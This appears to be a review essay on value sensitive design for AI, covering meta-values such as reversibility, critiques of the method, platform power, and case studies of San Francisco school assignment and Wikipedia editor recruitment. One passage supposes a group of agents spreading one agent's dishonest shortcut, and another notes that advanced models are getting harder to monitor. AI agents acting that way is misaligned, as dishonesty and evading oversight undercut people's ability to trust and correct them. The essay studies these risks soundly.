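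De Reuver and colleagues propose adding a fourth activity, reflexivity, to Friedman's conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Designers would keep asking whether they are still aiming at the right values. One tool for this is the "moral sandbox", a closed-off version of a platform where outsiders try things out while the designers watch for ethical problems. The researchers also recommend constant monitoring and small adjustments after release, since large changes become difficult once other companies have built on a platform.

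They illustrate the approach with ride-hailing. Uber hid passengers' names from drivers until the drivers had accepted a ride, partly to prevent discrimination. In a field experiment in Boston, drivers canceled on passengers with African American-sounding names more than twice as often as on passengers with white-sounding names. Hiding the names until then had left drivers free to discriminate by canceling. This is a good argument for monitoring, but a weaker illustration of ontological uncertainty, since talking to passengers beforehand might well have revealed the risk.

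In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, Van de Poel (2023) proposes meta-values, which constrain how a system may change, whatever task it performs. His candidates include reversibility, adaptability, transparency and accountability. For example, a system might store earlier versions of itself so that people can go back to one. People should also be able to find out how and why the system changed. He wants engineers to build in meta-values as hard constraints that the system cannot alter as it learns. He leaves out fairness and the avoidance of harm because what counts as fair or harmful depends more on the setting and may change.

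The tax example shows a limit of reversibility. Van de Poel asks only that people be able to reverse a system's evolution, since reversing all its consequences would be unrealistic. But the skewed records are one of those consequences, and the restored model would learn from them. A more useful constraint would cover the training data as well as the model.

Some meta-values are also much easier to guarantee than others. Keeping copies of a model where it cannot delete them is ordinary engineering, but there is no simple way to ensure that people understand why it changed. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. Monitoring also achieves little unless the results reach someone who can order a redesign.

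### The case against machine ethics

Researchers in machine ethics propose instead to give AI systems their own moral reasoning, so that the systems keep their development within bounds. Van de Poel opposed this in 2023. He thought artificial moral intelligence was still very far off, partly because nobody fully understands what human moral ability consists of. If responsible AI required artificial moral intelligence, he wrote, there would be good reason for a moratorium on AI. He also argued that adding machinery to control a complex system often makes its parts more dependent on one another, and so produces more surprises.

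In the same chapter, he called it unrealistic to fear that AI would surpass and replace humans in the foreseeable future. He was more worried about systems that were not intelligent enough for their tasks. These remarks are now mainly of historical interest. By late 2026, AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and AI agents often finished software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. Language models can also discuss moral questions in detail, which makes it harder to say that artificial moral reasoning is far off. A model that reasons well about ethics may still act badly, however. His argument about complexity does not depend on AI being limited, and it probably matters more now that agents do more on their own.

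### Does the account fit current AI?

The imagined tax network changes itself, whereas developers have usually released language models with fixed parameters, the numbers set during training, and later replaced them with newly trained versions. If a new version is less fair, the developers' redesign is at fault, and they may be able to bring back the old one. A model with fixed parameters can also behave differently because of its context, such as instructions, documents or messages from other agents. Restoring an earlier version would not undo that, because the model itself never changed.

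Suppose developers design a group of agents to work honestly, but the agents start copying one agent's dishonest shortcut. The group no longer serves honesty, even though each model's parameters stay the same. Whether this counts as disembodiment depends on what it means for a system to adapt itself. Van de Poel describes artificial agents as adjusting how they function in response to signals from their environment, and this description seems broad enough to include agents copying each other.

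He also suggested in his 2020 paper that it may sometimes be better to build values into technical norms than into the agents. In this example, a norm could limit which agents can see one another's work, though that would also make cooperation harder.

General-purpose models raise a further difficulty, because the test depends on what a system does when used properly. The proper use of a sea dike is clear enough, but the same language model may help one person write a will and another fix a program. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, point out that nobody can list all the possible uses and outputs of such a model. If so, nobody can confirm that it serves a value in all of them.

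A reasonable response is to apply the test to each product built on the model. An assistant for tax inspectors has a known purpose, a staff and an appeals procedure, so designers can work out what fairness requires of it. The model's developer cannot rely on this approach alone, since many people use a general chatbot directly for whatever they like. The developer can test a sample of uses and rule out some kinds of behavior in every use, but good results would be evidence mainly about similar uses.

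The developer also has to say which values the model is supposed to serve, because otherwise nobody can show later that the model has lost them. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They classed 53% as treating values as static, but that figure is uncertain because the reviewers agreed on this question only 51% of the time. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values at all, and concluded that 79% did not. Most used people's preferences instead, typically by asking which of two answers was better.

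## Choosing between values, and what happened when the method was used

A developer who has listed the values a system should serve still has to decide what to do when two of them conflict. Value sensitive design offers many ways to find these value tensions. Critics object that it gives designers no reason to put one value ahead of another, so the choice may depend on what the designers or the most vocal stakeholders want.

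### The missing ethical theory

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that VSD has no method for telling genuine moral values from "mere preferences, wishes, and whims". Jacobs and Huldtgren take up her argument in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments* (2018). As with the plaza survey, counting stakeholders' answers does not show who is right. Even if some values exist in every culture, as Friedman claims, that would not settle which of them should give way. The designers' own moral views also shape the result, so Jacobs and Huldtgren want them to state their principles at the start.

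Jacobs and Huldtgren recommend that designers adopt an ethical theory alongside VSD. General theories such as utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much good they do overall, are usually too abstract to settle a design question. Reasoning from past cases is more concrete, but people still need a principle to decide which similarities matter. Jacobs and Huldtgren therefore favor "mid-level" principles for a particular field, such as respect for autonomy in medical research. People who disagree about the foundations of ethics can often agree on these principles. Each one creates a duty that holds unless an equal or stronger duty conflicts with it. Designers work out what each duty requires in their case, then weigh the duties that conflict.

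This remedy runs into trouble when principles have to be weighed. Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge that people weigh the same principles very differently, and they leave the choice of theory to the designers. A team that wanted a particular result could probably find a theory to support it. Still, naming the theory is better than leaving the choice unexplained, because outsiders can then dispute the team's reasoning.

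Van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues (2026), in *The Need for Deployment Norms in Value Sensitive Data-Sharing Infrastructures*, apply the objection to governments whose agencies link their records. A city might combine transport and environmental data to run a low-emission zone, for example, and end up watching some groups more closely than others. From a review of the literature, van de Wal and colleagues identify three gaps in VSD:

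- It has no ethical commitment that determines when a value is binding or which values rank higher.
- It relies on stakeholders' agreement, which does not justify putting one value first.
- It has no systematic way to settle conflicts between values.

Earlier critics had already identified most of these gaps, but the gaps are more serious in this setting. Once agencies have built access rules into shared software, a priority that nobody justified becomes hard to reverse. With so many agencies involved, it may also be hard to find anyone who will take responsibility for it. Van de Wal and colleagues want officials to justify such choices by a separate set of standards before a system goes into use, but they leave defining those standards to later research.

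Their third point is overstated, because VSD does have a procedure for some conflicts. *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design* (Chen and Zhu, 2019) describes "value dams and flows", in which designers drop an option if even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to it (a dam) and adopt one that enough stakeholders like (a flow). This can produce a decision, but VSD still lacks a justification for the outcome, because designers count objections without judging their merit. If a few landlords strongly opposed a feature that protects tenants, the designers would drop it.

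### A compass and a floor

In *Value sensitive design as a formative framework*, Hendry, Friedman and Ballard (2021) explain why VSD leaves so many choices to designers. They contrast it with methods that prescribe a sequence of steps, and compare it to a compass for vaguely understood terrain. For example, VSD commits designers to addressing the interests of indirect stakeholders but lets them choose how. They warn that overly specific instructions may not fit the situation and could lead to designs that do more harm than good.

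This is a good defense of flexible procedures, but it doesn't answer the objection. A method can have flexible steps and still specify which values come first. A hospital, for example, can let surgeons choose how to operate and still forbid them to operate without consent.

Fixed principles for AI offer a better reply. Umbrello and van de Poel treat the four EU principles as values that any acceptable design must respect, which sets a floor under the stakeholders' wishes. In effect, this is the kind of mid-level theory that Jacobs and Huldtgren recommend. It deals with the worry about whims, since no amount of enthusiasm for a product can excuse a design that falls below the floor. But it leaves several kinds of conflict unsettled:

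- **Two respected values can conflict.** A tax office may need to know taxpayers' ethnicity to find out whether it inspects some groups too often. Collecting that information helps fairness but intrudes on privacy.
- **People can compete for the same benefit.** A school place that goes to one child cannot go to another, and either choice may respect everyone's rights.
- **People can agree on a value but not on its meaning.** Some think fairness requires equal treatment, and others think it requires extra help for people who start with less.

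In these cases somebody still has to choose, and it may not be the design team.

### Who gets to choose

*Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) lists power among the method's main unsolved problems. The list came from 41 researchers who met in Leiden. They observed that many VSD projects had assumed that organizations and laws would support "doing the right thing". Researchers also have power, because they decide which stakeholders to hear and what counts as a finding.

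*Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems* (Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues, 2021) examines how power affects designers whose product depends on other companies' technology. In 2017, for instance, Apple stopped iPhone apps from reading the hardware addresses of devices connected to the phone. Some apps had been looking up these addresses in public databases to work out where users were, which got around Apple's limits on location data. The change protected privacy but broke apps that needed the addresses to provide network services. The developers of those apps had no chance to find a way to protect privacy that kept their apps working.

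Jacobs and colleagues identify four factors that determine how power affects VSD. They studied app platforms and blockchains (shared records kept by many computers), but their analysis also applies to a developer who builds a product on another firm's AI model.

| Factor | Platforms and blockchains | A product built on another firm's AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralization | A platform's owner can impose its choices, while groups running a blockchain have to agree or risk deadlock | The model's provider decides alone |
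| Core or periphery | Changes to the core affect more groups, and outlying apps have to fit the core's rules | The developer controls the product but not the model |
| Timing | Technical interfaces can rule out a design in advance, and an app store can reject a finished one | The provider limits what the developer can adjust, and can later replace or withdraw the model |
| Phase of VSD | Power can affect how people define, weigh, build in and evaluate a value | The provider's terms may define harm, and its updates can make the developer's tests out of date |

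The conflict remains even when power is spread more widely. After an attacker took about $55 million from a fund on the Ethereum blockchain, the core developers released an update that reversed the theft. They put the community's trust ahead of the principle that nobody can alter past transactions. Most operators who validate transactions adopted the update, but a minority refused and continued the old record as Ethereum Classic.

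Jacobs and colleagues conclude that a meaningful use of VSD is "virtually non-viable" for app developers on a platform like Apple's. This is too strong, since developers can always collect less data, as Jacobs and colleagues themselves point out. A powerful platform owner can also do good on a large scale, as Apple did when it closed the loophole for every app at once.

An AI developer can similarly address some concerns but not others. Suppose a small company uses another firm's model to build a chatbot that advises tenants. The company can remove names from questions before sending them to the provider, show tenants the relevant housing law and pass difficult cases to a human adviser. But it probably cannot find out whether the people whose writing trained the model agreed to that use, or why the model gave a particular answer.

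The company may also be unable to keep to a choice it has already made. Suppose it chose to tell tenants frankly when their case is weak, because they said they preferred this to vague reassurance. If the provider then retrains the model to be more cautious about legal questions, it may unknowingly reverse that choice. The company could avoid this by running a model that it can download and keep unchanged, though it would still depend on whoever trained that model. Jacobs and colleagues advise designers to consider values when they choose a platform, and for this company the choice of provider may matter more than anything it does later.

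Some of the remedies are beyond any single design team. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that developers jointly pressure platform owners, and that regulators deal with monopolies and help monitor how power shifts.

### School places in San Francisco

An algorithm's objective can also settle a conflict between values without anyone noticing. San Francisco's public school district adopted an assignment algorithm in 2011, and its first stated goal was to reverse racial isolation. Families ranked as many schools as they liked, and the algorithm satisfied their preferences as far as places allowed. At oversubscribed elementary schools, siblings of current students had priority, followed by children from the areas with the lowest test scores. In December 2018 the school board voted to replace the system after finding that segregation had increased.

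Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, used VSD to analyze what had gone wrong, although VSD had not guided the original design. They identified the district's values from its policy documents, interviewed 13 parents, read 12 Reddit discussions and analyzed 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017. For each value, they found an underlying assumption that had failed in practice.

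| Value | Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Families would accept their assignment once they had an explanation | None of the parents interviewed felt they clearly understood the algorithm, and many thought it was mostly a lottery |
| Equity and diversity | All families could take part equally | Some families lacked the time to research schools or the transport to reach them |
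| School quality | Competition for students would improve schools | Reputation and stereotypes drove demand, and unpopular schools lacked the resources to attract applicants |
| Community | Local schools would have room for local children | Some schools were too small for all the children in their area |

The algorithm worked well for disadvantaged children when measured by how many preferences it satisfied. Of the children with priority for living in a low-scoring area, 96% got their first choice, compared with 58% of other children. But the children with priority enrolled in schools where, on average, 45.0% of third graders met the state's English standard, compared with 57.2% at other children's schools. The priority did help, since the average for schools in their own neighborhoods was 31.6%, but it could not help a family without a car reach a better school across the city. If such a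 family ranked a nearby school first, a place there still counted as a satisfied preference.

Families' preferences were already divided by race and income, so an algorithm that satisfied them could not produce mixed schools. By making preferences the algorithm's objective, the district had in effect put choice above integration, contrary to its own list of goals. Sending children to their neighborhood school instead would please parents who live near popular schools, but it would take away an option that disadvantaged families used. About three-quarters of the children with priority enrolled outside the low-scoring areas. A minimum set of basic principles would not be enough to choose between these policies.

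Robertson and colleagues think that designers who had talked to families early might have discovered that acceptance depended on trust in the district. This is plausible, since a few interviews would probably have exposed the confusion about the algorithm. It is less clear that interviews would have predicted segregation, which depended on thousands of families' choices. The researchers had trouble reaching the families who mattered most. Of the twelve interviewed parents who described their backgrounds, only one reported a low income, none identified as Black, and all lived in a household where someone had a college degree. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They measured outcomes for one year of the existing system but did not test a design made with VSD.

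### Recruiting editors on Wikipedia

In *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018) used VSD, together with user-centered and participatory design, to guide the building of a tool from the start. The tool recommends newcomers to WikiProjects, groups of volunteers who improve Wikipedia's coverage of a subject. The number of WikiProjects peaked at about 2,157, but only 506 were active in July 2017.

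The team surveyed 59 members of 17 WikiProjects and found a value tension. Organizers preferred recruits with some experience, while Wikipedia as a whole badly needed to keep beginners. Organizers also wanted to choose the recruits themselves, and one said the aim was "not to coldly spam invites by algorithm".

To handle these conflicts, the team dropped options that some stakeholders strongly opposed, such as automatic invitations. Where preferences differed, it tried several designs in parallel. It ranked beginners separately from more experienced newcomers so that the experienced ones would not crowd out the beginners. It also used four matching algorithms, two based on how well newcomers' interests fit a project's topic and two based on their links with its members. During the trial, the team rewrote its explanations and screened out editors with a record of vandalism after organizers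 complained.

Over six months, 16 organizers received 385 recommendations and sent 100 invitations. They invited beginners and experienced newcomers at almost the same rate, so the separate rankings seem to have worked. However, the invitations helped experienced newcomers but did not keep beginners editing. Zhu and colleagues compared editing within the project in the week before and the week after the invitation. Experienced newcomers invited by organizers kept up 81% of their earlier editing, compared with 38% for similar newcomers who received nothing. Among beginners, the figures were about 19% and 18%. One beginner replied that they could not find the project's page.

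The invitations may not have caused the gain for experienced newcomers, because organizers chose whom to invite and may have picked the people most likely to stay. When the researchers sent a standard invitation to randomly chosen newcomers, it had no measurable effect. This could be because organizers were good at picking people who would stay, or because their personal messages and later help made the difference.

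The team's measure of accuracy also favored the organizers, who had the power to invite newcomers. Zhu and colleagues judged the algorithms by organizers' ratings and invitations. The best-rated algorithm simply counted a newcomer's edits to articles in the project's field, and averaged 3.24 out of 5. One that looked for messages to current members averaged only 2.33, and the team withdrew it after the first batch because its rationale confused some organizers. Yet an earlier analysis of 15 years of WikiProject records had found that newcomers with personal ties to members also did well. If organizers were wrong to doubt this, their ratings would hide the mistake. Van de Wal and colleagues see this danger in relying on stakeholders' agreement.

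### What VSD projects leave out

Many other applications stop at analysis. Chen and Zhu examined a tool that draws a map of an online class discussion, with the most active students in the center. They saw that it pushes quiet students to the edge, where classmates can easily spot them, and suggested letting students hide their names. This was a conceptual investigation, so they did not interview students or measure the effect of any change. In *Keeping Community in the Loop*, Smith, Yu and colleagues applied the approach from the recruitment study to a machine learning system that Wikipedia's editors already used. The purpose was again to understand stakeholders' values rather than to design the system.

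In 2023 Gerdes and Frandsen published a systematic review of what happened to the technical investigations in almost three decades of VSD. According to Van de Wal and colleagues, the review found that researchers carry out these investigations in very different ways and that the methods need further development. Van de Poel observed in 2024 that work on design for values has often concentrated on finding and specifying values, and less on turning them into technology and realizing them in practice. Jacobs and colleagues add that most practitioners do not repeat the three investigations throughout a project, although the method calls for it.

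These habits make it hard to tell how well VSD works. The early projects only had to show that designers could take values into account, and the work on browser cookies did that. Friedman and colleagues want later projects to show how to do it well and what effects it has. They call for a collection of failed as well as successful projects, so researchers can tell whether the method or the designers were at fault. They also suggest testing whether stakeholders find the results more acceptable than those of ordinary design. The Wikipedia study could not test this because organizers had no recommender built without VSD to compare. Another suggestion is to try VSD where ordinary design has already failed. San Francisco's replacement for its school algorithm would have been a natural candidate.
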